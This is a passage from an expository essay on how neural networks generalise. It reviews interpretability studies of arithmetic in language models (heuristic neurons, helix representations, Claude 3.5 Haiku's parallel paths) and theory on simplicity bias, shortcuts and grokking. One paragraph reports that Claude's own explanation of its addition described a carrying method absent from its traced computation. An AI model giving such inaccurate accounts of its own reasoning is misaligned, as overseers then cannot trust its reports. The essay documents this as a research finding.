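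To find which components mattered, the researchers ran the model on one problem and replaced a single component's output with its output on another problem, such as 21 + 17. A component mattered if this made the right answer less likely or the other problem's answer more likely. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the feed-forward networks in the middle and late layers then produce the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with average activations, the circuit still reproduced 96% of the full model's performance, measured by how high the right answer scored relative to the top-scoring token.

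They then repeated the procedure for single neurons, and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough in the later layers. Leaving out some details of the later processing, these neurons affect the score of a possible answer r to a problem x by simple addition:

score(r) = Σₙ aₙ(x) · vₙ(r)

Here aₙ(x) is how strongly neuron n activates on the problem, and vₙ(r) is how much the neuron's output weights raise the score of r. One neuron activates on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a number's remainder, to a pattern of digits, or to two equal operands. Together, such rules might pick out 158, the answer to 226 − 68. Only three of the 31 numbers from 150 to 180 end in 8, and a second range rule, say for 140 to 160, would leave just 158.

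Combining narrow rules also reduces how much a network has to learn. Ten rules for the last digit and a hundred for ranges of ten numbers could identify every result from 0 to 999, whereas a table of all the sums with results in that range would need about half a million entries.

Nikankin and colleagues classified the neurons automatically. For each neuron, they listed the problems it contributed to most and compared them with the problems a candidate rule covers. If the overlap exceeded 60%, they counted the neuron as implementing that rule. They classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation this way.

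Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, with a larger drop on problems the rule covered than on others. Much of the accuracy remained, presumably because other rules still promoted the right answer. The researchers then switched off the neurons whose rules applied to each problem. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. They also found that the final rules had accumulated gradually between training steps 23,000 and 143,000, with no sign that a different mechanism had come first.

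These experiments are good evidence that the neurons produce the answers, but weaker evidence that the model has no algorithm. The researchers chose the categories by looking at the neurons, and an overlap of 60% is a loose match. A simple version of the view also does not easily explain the model's mistakes. If mistakes came from gaps between the rules, fewer rules should apply to the problems the model gets wrong. But when Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones, they found that *more* heuristic neurons applied to the wrong ones on average, though the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support on those problems. An algorithm carried out imprecisely could fail in the same way.

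The main difficulty is that a neuron can activate on results ending in 8 only if its input already carries some information about the result. Classifying the neuron doesn't explain where that information came from. The network could do a proper calculation earlier, with the neurons merely translating its result into token scores.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for such a calculation in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that these models represent a number a approximately as

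helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The nine numbers in the brackets are a itself and a cosine and sine for each T. The matrix C maps them to the model's much longer list of activations. Each cosine and sine pair places a on a circle, and adding T to a moves it once around, like the hand of a clock. On the circle with T = 10, the position gives the last digit of a.

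Addition then becomes rotation. To add 36 and 59 on the ten-step circle, where each step is 36 degrees, we turn by 216 degrees for the 6 and 324 for the 9. The total is 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which ends at the position of 5. On the hundred-step circle, we turn by 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342, the position of 95. The hundred-step circle would be enough alone if the model were exact, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error gives a wrong answer. On the ten-step circle they are 36 degrees apart.

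Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by giving GPT-J a sum with a different first number and replacing the activations at that number's token with the helix for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial fit with the same number of terms. At the last position, they used a helix for a + b, which also had nine numbers. At some layers, it had more effect than a general-purpose summary of the activations with 27 dimensions. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to the last position. Feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later ones convert it into an answer.

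But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one. They suspect that the model uses identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. We therefore know that the model represents the result as a helix, but not whether it computes that result by trigonometry or by many partial rules. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. The helix had less influence in Llama, the most accurate of the three. For integer division and multiplication by 1.5, the helix also captured less than the general-purpose summary did.

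A wave alone doesn't show that a model can use remainders. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. The LSTM's number representations had a stronger wave of period 10 than the transformer's, yet a linear probe could recover the last digit from them no better than chance. The same kind of probe scored 85 on the transformer, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The average representation can vary with the last digit, which produces the wave, while numbers that share a last digit differ so much in other ways that the ten groups overlap. Kantamneni and Tegmark's case still holds because they also intervened on the model.

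The neurons and the helix are probably parts of one computation.

Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons as sums of waves in a, b and a + b, and the modelled inputs gave about 75% of the performance of the real ones. A neuron that responds only to the peaks of a wave with period 10 will activate on results with certain last digits, so Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a remainder heuristic. A neuron that responds only to the peaks of a wave with period 100 would look like a range rule. Many of the heuristics may therefore be different ways of reading the same representation of the sum.

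### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic traced the same sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. They approximated the model's feed-forward networks with a larger set of units, called features, that are easier to interpret than neurons, and followed how these affect each other. Two paths lead to the answer:

| Path | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | a number near 36 plus a number near 60 | the sum is near 92 |
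| Last digit | a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | the sum ends in 5 |

The model combines the two and outputs 95. When the researchers asked it how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The traced computation contained no such procedure, so a model's own explanation is poor evidence about its method.

The last-digit path is a small lookup table, and the model also uses its entries outside written sums. The feature for 6 plus 9 activates in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes, so it probably ends at minute 45. The feature also activates in academic citations, such as one for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995. That year is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced this feature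 with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The program view predicts this reuse, which a collection of rules tied to particular contexts would not produce.

Even so, the researchers concluded that the model uses several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent procedure. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the very last layers.

### When rules become an algorithm

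The two paths together can give the exact answer, though neither can alone. One way to combine them is to take, from the numbers ending in the table's last digit, the one closest to the rough estimate. If the last digit is 5 and the estimate is 92, the candidates are 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest. This method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 89 would be 6 away from 95, and the method would give 85.

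If the estimate is always close enough for two-digit numbers, this short procedure works for every two-digit sum. It would then be an algorithm for that problem, though not the one taught in schools. Running the two paths in parallel doesn't make it a bag of heuristics, since the addition algorithms in some digital circuits also compute several remainders separately and combine them at the end.

To judge whether a network has learned a general algorithm, we have to check how the number of rules grows with the problem as well as whether the answers are right, because a complete lookup table would also be right on every input. Suppose the rough estimate is typically off by 3%. For sums above about 167, the error can exceed 5, and the method starts to fail. The network could fix this by learning finer size rules for each new range, so that the number of rules grows with the range. Or it could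 handle the tens as it handles the ones, passing on a carry, and use the same few steps for every further digit. I would call only the second solution an algorithm for addition in general. We cannot determine from the tracing of 36 + 59 which solution Claude has, because the two can behave identically on two-digit numbers.

Marcus reports a mistake that looks like a failure of this kind of method. Claude once gave 8.8 − 8.11 as −0.31, which is exactly 1 less than the right answer, 0.69. This error would result if a precise path got the digits after the decimal point right but a size path took 8.11 for the larger number, though one example cannot establish that this happened.

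How a model splits numbers into tokens also affects what it learns. Nikankin and colleagues point out that the methods people use depend on separating a number into digits, which Llama3-8B cannot do directly when a number is a single token. Fu and colleagues trained networks on addition alone and found that sums spread over several tokens led to circular representations, because the network has to compute each token of the answer as a sum modulo 1,000. With single-token sums, the kind of representation depended on the optimiser. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) fully verifies a small transformer that adds multi-digit numbers. When the researchers placed it inside a larger untrained network and trained the combined network on addition and subtraction, the addition circuits were used for both. So training can produce a reusable procedure for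 addition, but this doesn't show that training on general text does.

### The same sum in digits, words and code

If a model's rules were very narrow, it might have one set for "7 + 5 =", another for a word problem about apples and a third for a line of Python. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in three Llama models with one to eight billion parameters. The format clearly affects accuracy. Llama-3-8B got 75.4% of multiplications right in digits, 96.9% in code and 65.3% in word problems.

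Using Nikankin and colleagues' methods, the researchers found the important neurons separately for each format and selected those that appeared in all three sets. Performance remained nearly intact when they replaced the other late-layer neurons with averages. Removing only the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

Naganna and colleagues next took problems that a model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the model uses the same circuit across formats and fails when it activates that circuit incorrectly.

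The repair tells us less than the percentages suggest, because the successful run had the same numbers and the copied activations came from the late layers, where the answer becomes readable. Copying them may have supplied the answer itself. The repair does show that the formats share a late stage that turns an answer into a token, but the models might calculate the answer differently before that stage. The neurons' roles were also only partly stable. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same categories of heuristic in all three formats, although the categories overlapped considerably.

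This means the network does not use a completely separate set of narrow rules for each format. The shared neurons could be either a set of such rules or the last step of an algorithm.

### Comparing 110 centimetres with 1.2 metres

Quantities with units allow a more direct test, because the correct rule is easy to state and the obvious heuristics sometimes contradict it. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, questions such as which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m. Let r₁ and r₂ be the two numbers and s₁ and s₂ the sizes of their units. The first quantity is larger exactly when

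log(r₁/r₂) + log(s₁/s₂) > 0

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the first term is about 1.96, which favours 110 cm because its number is larger, and the second is −2, which favours 1.2 m because its unit is larger. The total is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer.

The models did well when the total was far from zero and much worse when it was close. That alone proves little, since a model that converted the units imprecisely would also struggle with close comparisons. Sasaki and colleagues therefore fitted simple predictors to the strength of a model's preference for one answer over the other. These are the shares of variation that three of them explained on new metric lengths for Qwen3-4B-Base. "Close" means that the longer quantity is at most about 1.6 times the shorter:

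| Information given to the predictor | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The total in the correct rule | 69.0% | 2.2% |
| Whether each quantity, on a common scale, exceeds various thresholds | 71.3% | 2.7% |
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 81.7% | 76.3% |

On close comparisons, the model's preferences follow the two crude cues and are almost unrelated to the true difference. Random errors in converting units would not produce this pattern. The same trend appeared in the other models and unit systems, and more flexible predictors supported it.

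The researchers also found directions in the models' activations that correspond to the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units. They replaced the values along these directions with values from other questions and checked whether the answer changed as expected. This worked better than the same procedure with the two quantities on a common scale. However, the expected answer came from adding the two exact differences, which is the correct rule above with its terms reordered. The intervention therefore supports the claim that models handle numbers and units separately, while the evidence that they combine them crudely comes from the fitted predictors.

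This is stronger evidence for the heuristics view than the arithmetic neurons are, because it comes from cases where a heuristic and the correct rule give different answers. But it covers only immediate answers from fairly small models, and a model that writes out the conversion first may do better.

### What the view predicts

A network that adds using a bag of heuristics should lose accuracy on numbers longer than those in training as soon as they leave the range its rules cover. The rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5 works at any length, but a rule for sums near 92 doesn't help with a sum near 92 million. The view therefore predicts that the network will still get the last digits right but will get the middle digits and the overall size wrong.

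On this view, a network should need a lot of training to adjust when the rules of a task change. Switching from decimal to base nine changes the last digit of the sum for 36 of the 81 pairs of digits, and practice on 7 + 8 should help little with 5 + 6. The Breakout network suggests that even smaller changes can hurt performance if many rules depend on the same detail.

Larger networks should still perform worse on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Nikankin and colleagues found similar heuristics in Llama3-8B and the much larger Llama3-70B, which fits this prediction, although two sizes are too few to show a trend. Mitchell suggests that we may have to constrain machines to make them form more abstract models. Zarechnev's adder, for example, was too small to hold a large collection of rules. If Mitchell is right and Furman is wrong about the effect of size, a larger network trained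 on the same sums could score higher than a small one on numbers of familiar length but no better on longer numbers.

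## The view that a preference for simple functions explains generalisation

The simplicity view holds that training tends to pick a simple function from the many that fit the examples, and that such a function will usually be right about new inputs too, however the network computes it. Unlike the program view and the heuristics view, it does not describe a mechanism inside the network. Researchers call the tendency to pick simple functions simplicity bias, and most count a function as simple if it has a short description.

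### Flexible models that favour simple fits

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the random-label experiment never required a new theory, because much older methods behave in the same way. One example is a polynomial with powers of x up to 150, which can pass through almost any set of points but might swing wildly between them. Wilson adds a penalty of 2^j times the square of the coefficient of x^j, so for coefficients of the same size, the penalty doubles with each higher power. If the points lie on a straight line, that line is the good fit with the smallest penalty. If the points are pure noise, the polynomial can still fit them perfectly by using its high powers.

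A Gaussian process does the same with photographs. This standard statistical method predicts the label of a new input from the training labels, giving more weight to training inputs that resemble it. Wilson and Izmailov used one in 2020 to repeat the CIFAR-10 experiment with partly random labels. It fitted every training label. Its accuracy on new photographs was reasonable at first and fell steadily as the share of random labels grew, as it had for the neural networks.

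A Gaussian process of this kind compares inputs by a fixed formula, so there is no reason to expect a learned program inside it. A network's ability to fit noise and still generalise on real data is therefore not evidence that it has learned a program.

According to Wilson, though, a Gaussian process usually measures similarity in a way its designer chose, whereas a neural network learns its own measure. Two photographs of faces turned at the same angle may have very different pixels, but a network can learn to represent them similarly. It can then estimate an angle of 60 degrees after training only on distant angles, which a comparison of raw pixels could not do. The simplicity view does not describe how the network computes this measure, so it does not settle that part of the dispute about mechanisms.

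### An experiment with 128 inputs

If simplicity bias causes generalisation, weakening the bias should make generalisation worse. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, tested this on functions that take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They wrote each function as a string of its 128 answers and measured its complexity K by how much a method related to zip compression could shorten the string.

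They first set the weights of an untrained ten-layer network at random a hundred million times and recorded the function it computed each time. With a standard spread of weights, the probability of a particular function fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the function's complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two effects cancel. The network was therefore about as likely to produce a function of low complexity as one of high complexity, even though nearly all functions are complex.

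A much wider spread of weights weakens this bias in networks whose units apply tanh, an S-shaped function. When Mingard and colleagues made the spread eight times as wide, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this no longer offset the larger number of complex functions. Even a small shortfall has a large effect. If a function's probability fell with its complexity K as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 120 would together be 1,024 times as likely as functions of complexity 20.

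The researchers then trained both versions until they fitted 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance. The network with the standard spread made far fewer errors than the one with the wide spread when the target function was simple, but both did badly on very complex targets. The two networks had the same architecture, training examples and optimiser, so the comparison is good evidence that simplicity bias improves generalisation when the target is simple.

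Mingard and colleagues also roughly predicted how complex the learned functions would be, without simulating training. They multiplied the probability of each complexity under random weights by the chance that the best functions of that complexity would fit the training set. The prediction matched the main trends in the trained networks, so gradient descent behaved much as if it drew random weights until some fitted the training set. Wilson cites experiments in which people drew weights this way for small networks and got competitive accuracy on new inputs.

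On the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider spreads and more layers also increased the error on new images. These networks were plain ones trained on 1,000 and 5,000 images, and Mingard and colleagues accept that the optimiser adds other useful biases, which may matter considerably in large language models. The method also treats two networks as identical if they give the same 128 answers, so it can't distinguish a network that computes a simple function directly from one that uses a roundabout collection of rules.

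### Double descent

Classical statistics predicts that as a model grows, its error on new inputs will fall while it captures more of the pattern, then rise as it starts to fit noise. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a second fall, which physicists had already described in 1989. Once a model is larger than it needs to be to fit the training data perfectly, further growth often reduces its error again, sometimes below the earlier minimum. This pattern is called double descent.

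Linear regression shows how this happens. Suppose there are n noisy examples and d adjustable coefficients. When d is well below n, the model can't fit the noise closely. When d equals n, usually only one setting of the coefficients fits every example, and it may include huge positive and negative values. The error on new examples peaks here because no other setting fits. When d exceeds n, infinitely many settings fit, and gradient descent started from zero finds the one whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum. More coefficients make smaller sums possible. For example, a single coefficient must be 1 to turn an input of 1 into an output of 1. If four coefficients each multiply a copy of that input, each can be ¼, and their squares add up to only ¼.

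Sterkenburg and colleagues recount Belkin's argument that a larger family of functions includes every function in the smaller family, so the simplest function that fits the data perfectly in the larger family must be at least as simple as the one in the smaller family. Wilson reports a matching pattern in an image network. As its layers were made wider, the number of directions in which the data determine the weights first rose and then fell, and the test error fell with it in the second phase. Wilson also points to evidence that large trained networks can be compressed to smaller files than small trained networks.

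Some statisticians dispute parts of this account. Curth and colleagues found that for several older methods the second descent disappears if we count only the parameters that effectively influence predictions, though they did not examine deep networks. In any case, double descent occurs in linear regression, so finding it in a neural network does not show whether the network has learned an algorithm.

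### The description-length bound

A theorem also connects short descriptions to low error. Before seeing any data, we choose a code that gives each possible function its own string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. If K is the length of a function's string, the values of 2^(−K) for all the functions add up to at most 1.

Take one function and n examples drawn independently from the training distribution. By a standard inequality of Hoeffding's, the probability that the function's true error rate exceeds its error rate on the sample by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). We want the total probability of being misled by any function to be at most δ, so we allow each function a share of δ · 2^(−K). Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to this share and solving for t gives the margin for that function. The shares add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, no function in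 the whole code exceeds its margin, and this includes the one that training selects after looking at the data. For a function that fits every training example, the result is

error ≤ √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

With n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and δ = 0.05, a rule of 1,000 bits has an error of at most 0.083. (A sharper version for perfect fits drops the square root and divides by n instead of 2n, which gives 0.014.) A function that reproduces 50,000 random ten-way labels needs about 166,000 bits, which gives a bound of 1.07. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the formula correctly guarantees nothing for this function.

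The bound is useful only if we can find a short description of the trained network. The small Inception network from the random-label experiment takes 53 million bits to store at 32 bits per parameter. At that length the formula bounds the error rate at 19, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Compression can lower the bound a great deal. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues proved, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters. To get the same guarantee from the simple formula above, a network that fits the training data perfectly would need a description of only about 4,000 bits.

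However, a short description does not have to be an algorithm for the problem. The addition rule that uses only six columns gets about two sums in 100,000 wrong, but it can't be much longer than a program for ordinary addition, and it would fit 50,000 random training sums perfectly more than a third of the time. When it does, the bound gives both rules nearly the same guarantee. That guarantee would be correct for both, since both are almost always right on random sums, but it would not show which rule the network had learned.

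### Small weights and short programs

Why would training find a function with a short description? Weight decay offers one possible reason. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), Musat proves that, for one kind of transformer, the smallest weights that can compute a function are closely related to the shortest program for it:

smallest ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / qᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

Here θ is the list of weights, and ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of their absolute values, each raised to the power p. With p = 2 it is the sum of squares, which weight decay keeps small. All weights are multiples of a fixed step q and stay below a fixed maximum. K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the function f, and ~ means the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

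The transformer is looped, meaning it applies the same block of layers repeatedly until it signals that it has finished. Each pass adds a blank position that it can use as memory, so it can run any program, given enough passes.

The proof first turns a network into a program. Each non-zero weight has size at least q, so it adds at least qᵖ to the sum, and the left-hand side is at least the number of non-zero weights, m. We can delete neurons with no incoming weights, which leaves at most about m neurons. To describe the network, we list the positions of its non-zero weights, at about log₂ m bits each, and add a few bits for their values and a fixed program that simulates the transformer. This description has about m log₂ m bits, and it can't be shorter than the shortest program for f, which has length K(f). So m must be at least about K(f)/log₂ K(f).

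The second half turns a program into a network. Musat stores the program's bits in the positions of the non-zero entries of a large, mostly empty grid of weights. The k entries can be arranged in so many ways that each entry's position can represent about log₂ K(f) bits of the program. Two counters, which need comparatively few weights, step through the rows and columns to read the pattern. The network writes the recovered program into its memory and runs it with a fixed set of weights that simulate a universal computer. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives roughly 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest size, each carrying about 20 bits.

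The proof depends on both unusual features of the transformer. Without a loop, the network could not run an arbitrary program, and with unlimited precision, a single small weight could contain a whole program in its digits. Ordinary transformers don't loop internally, although they can loop by generating text and reading it back. Musat expects the result to hold for most looped networks that can run any program.

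The theorem doesn't cover training, since it concerns the smallest weights that exist and gradient descent may never find them. A parity function has a very short program and so, by the same construction, a network with small weights, but we have seen that training can fail to learn it. The penalty on the weights must also suit the complexity of the task. Mingard and colleagues' finding that random weights already favour simple functions can't easily supply the missing account of training. Musat shows that as looped networks with independently drawn weights get wider, either almost none of them have small weights or almost none ever produce any output.

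Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, proves a related result without loops. The result applies to residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output, and to functions whose inputs and outputs are real numbers. Jacot measures a function's complexity by the number of AND, OR and NOT gates in a circuit that approximates it, rather than by program length. These measures can differ widely, because a loop that runs a thousand times is short as a program but needs about a thousand copies of its body in a circuit.

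Jacot's measure of the weights also differs from the one used in weight decay. It adds up their absolute values, counting a connection more heavily if it has more effect on the output. Minimising this measure leads to a circuit whose size is at most about the square of the smallest possible size. If 1,000 gates are enough, the circuit could have up to about a million. A circuit that large could contain many redundant rules, so even a network that reached this minimum might not contain a compact procedure.

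The result applies to functions that are hard to approximate, for which halving the error multiplies the circuit size by more than four. Averaging several such functions of moderate complexity gives a function that isn't much more complex. Jacot hopes to use this property to prove that gradient descent finds circuits that are nearly as small as possible, but has not yet done so.

### The objection to Occam's razor

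Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that networks may favour functions with small weights or short descriptions, but question why this preference should lead to good predictions. Its defenders often present it as a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, and the name makes the preference sound already justified.

The theorems of classical learning theory are about whole classes of functions. A class counts as simple if its functions can fit only a limited variety of labellings. Each function in the class can be arbitrarily complicated, so a short list of very intricate functions gets the same guarantee as an equally short list of straight lines. The newer explanation appeals instead to the simplicity of the single function that training returns. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for single functions, and the length of a function's description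 depends on the language chosen to describe it.

An example from Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, shows the difficulty. Suppose that an unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range, and that it returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most of us would guess f(x) = x and predict that it returns 0 for 0. But

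f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), modulo 19,

fits the three examples equally well and returns 9 for 0. We might defend the first guess by noting that it belongs to a small class, the 361 functions of the form ax + b. The second function also belongs to a class of 361, which we get by fixing its cubic and squared terms and varying the rest. If we had chosen that class before seeing the data, classical theory would support it just as well.

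The description-length bound uses the length of a function's description to limit that function's error, so it looks like the theorem that Sterkenburg and colleagues say is missing. They discuss bounds of this type and reply that these depend on a code chosen in advance, and are tight only if the functions that fit happen to be short in that code. The derivation supports them. It relies only on there being few short strings, and doesn't assume that functions with short descriptions are natural or smooth. At most 2^1001 functions can have descriptions of up to 1,000 bits, which makes them a small class in the classical sense. If we had given the odd cubic function a short string in advance, it would have received the same guarantee as f(x) = x.

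Wilson responds to the problem of language by arguing that changing the language typically alters description lengths by kilobytes at most, which is negligible next to terabytes of data. But a kilobyte matters for CIFAR-10. Adding one, or about 8,000 bits, to our 1,000-bit rule raises its bound from 0.083 to 0.25. His argument is stronger for a language model with an enormous training set.

The bound is also weak when labels are noisy. Suppose a 1,000-bit rule is right about 90% of 50,000 training pictures, and a network follows the rule on those but memorises the other 10%. Specifying 5,000 arbitrary exceptions takes about 39,000 more bits, so the bound on the network's error is at least 0.53. Its actual error might be much lower if each memorised exception affects only pictures almost identical to it. The bound for the rule alone is 0.10 + 0.083, or about 0.18, but extending it to the network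 requires a separate argument that memorising the exceptions adds little error. Bartlett and colleagues have given such arguments for linear models and some simplified networks, in which the learned function splits into a simple part that predicts and a spiky part that fits the noise.

This objection is weaker than it first appears, because the bound doesn't assume that the world is simple. It limits a trained network's error if the network fits its data and has a short description in a code fixed beforehand. We can check whether a short description exists by compressing the network, as Lotfi and colleagues did. Classical theory depends on the data in a similar way, since a small class of functions gives low error only if it contains one that fits the data.

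The bound doesn't explain why short functions fit photographs and text so well. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several possible reasons. The world itself may be simple, the way people collect and label data may produce simple patterns, or particular kinds of data, such as natural images, may have statistical regularities that networks happen to exploit well. They endorse none of these, and regard the last as something of a retreat from a general principle. They also cite Teney and colleagues' finding that the usual simplicity bias suits images better than some other data, such as tables. Similarly, in Mingard and colleagues' experiment, the bias helped a lot with simple targets but was of little use with complex ones.

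### Unfamiliar inputs and shortcuts

None of these guarantees covers out-of-distribution generalisation. Hoeffding's inequality relates a function's error on a sample to its error on the distribution the sample came from, so a function can satisfy the bound and still be wrong about every input that this distribution never produces. If the distribution contains only ten-digit sums, two functions that agree on all of them have the same error in the bound, even if they disagree on every longer sum.

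Simplicity bias might still determine which of the two a network learns, but the outcome depends on the measure of simplicity. If the measure is program length, the network probably learns the function that works for all lengths, as proponents of the program view assume. Musat's measure is similar, since it applies to functions of strings of any length. Jacot's measure can't settle the question because it applies to circuits, which have a fixed number of inputs. To predict how a network will handle longer inputs, we would have to know which measure its training follows.

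A preference for simplicity can also favour the wrong rule. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were trying to send the training labels in as few bits as possible. It first sends a rule and then whatever corrections the rule requires:

total cost = length of the rule + N × average correction per example

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and 0.5 bits per example to correct, while the true rule takes 2,000 bits to describe and 0.1 bits per example to correct. The true rule needs 1,900 more bits for its description but 0.4 fewer bits for each example, so its total is smaller only after 4,750 examples. With less data, the shortcut is the simpler explanation overall.

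Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as smaller or larger than 5. The digit's shape determined the answer, apart from some noise, while its colour was an easy but less reliable clue. With few examples the networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to shape. In a second set of experiments, the images had small watermarks that predicted the label better than shape did, but a network could use them only by memorising many arbitrary patterns. The networks relied on shape with a moderate amount of data and switched to the watermarks with more. The extra data made them more accurate on images like those they had trained on, but less accurate on images where the watermarks no longer helped.

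The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across the settings, although the networks switched more gradually than the theory implies. This agreement is impressive, but the predictions were not entirely independent of how the networks learn. Marty and colleagues estimated the length of each rule by training networks on data where only one clue was informative and measuring how quickly they learned it. "Simple" here therefore means easy for that network to learn, and the experiment shows that how easily a network learns each clue separately predicts which one it will use when several are available.

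More data of the same kind can't correct a shortcut that never fails in training. If every malignant lesion had a ruler beside it and no benign one did, the rule about rulers would need no corrections, so it would stay simpler than the medical rule. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* therefore recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that have long resisted solution. One of its proposals is to train a deliberately limited network first and treat its success as a sign that the data contain a shortcut. That makes sense for recognising objects, where a trivial correct rule is unlikely to exist. It would be a mistake for addition, where the correct rule is short, so the success of Zarechnev's 57-parameter adder is no reason to suspect a shortcut.

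## Modular addition, where the learned algorithm has been read from the weights

Addition is a good task for checking whether a network that generalises has learned a short, general rule. Researchers have checked this most thoroughly with modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p. Clocks work this way with p = 12, so five hours after 10 o'clock it is 3 o'clock. There are only p² possible input pairs, so researchers can test a network on all of them, and the networks that learn the task are small enough to analyse in detail.

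### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in the gaps in tables of this kind, mostly with p = 97. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the networks had to learn from the equations alone how the symbols were related.

In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, a network with about 400,000 parameters learned division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. The network trained on half of the equations and got nearly all of them right within 1,000 steps. It showed hardly any ability on the other half until step 100,000, and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. They named this late jump grokking.

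The delay before generalisation depends heavily on the amount of training data. In one table, each entry combined two of the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. With 25–30% of that table in the training set, removing another 1% lengthened the typical time to generalisation by 40–50%. With plenty of data, accuracy on training equations and unseen ones rose more or less together.

The networks never generalised on the short rule x³ + xy² + y, even when trained on 95% of the table for 100,000 steps. They did learn a rule that used division when y was odd and subtraction when y was even. The length of a rule on paper is therefore a poor guide to whether a network will learn it.

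### The trigonometric algorithm

Power and colleagues noticed that some networks arranged the numbers in a circle, but did not work out how the networks calculated their answers. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a one-layer transformer did addition modulo p = 113. The network quickly fitted the 30% of the 12,769 pairs it was trained on, but got nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training set.

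The network first places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, it represents the number a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/p. With k = 1, the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go round the circle once, in order. With k = 2, each step is twice as long, so they go round twice.

The network then combines the two numbers using the identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

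where x is the angle of a and y is the angle of b. The results are the cosine and sine for a + b. A full turn changes neither of them, so the network needs no separate step to find the remainder.

Finally, it compares this point with the point for every possible answer c:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here when c is the right answer. By the same kind of identity, each term is a fixed multiple of the cosine for a + b plus a fixed multiple of the sine, so the output weights can do this step by multiplying and adding.

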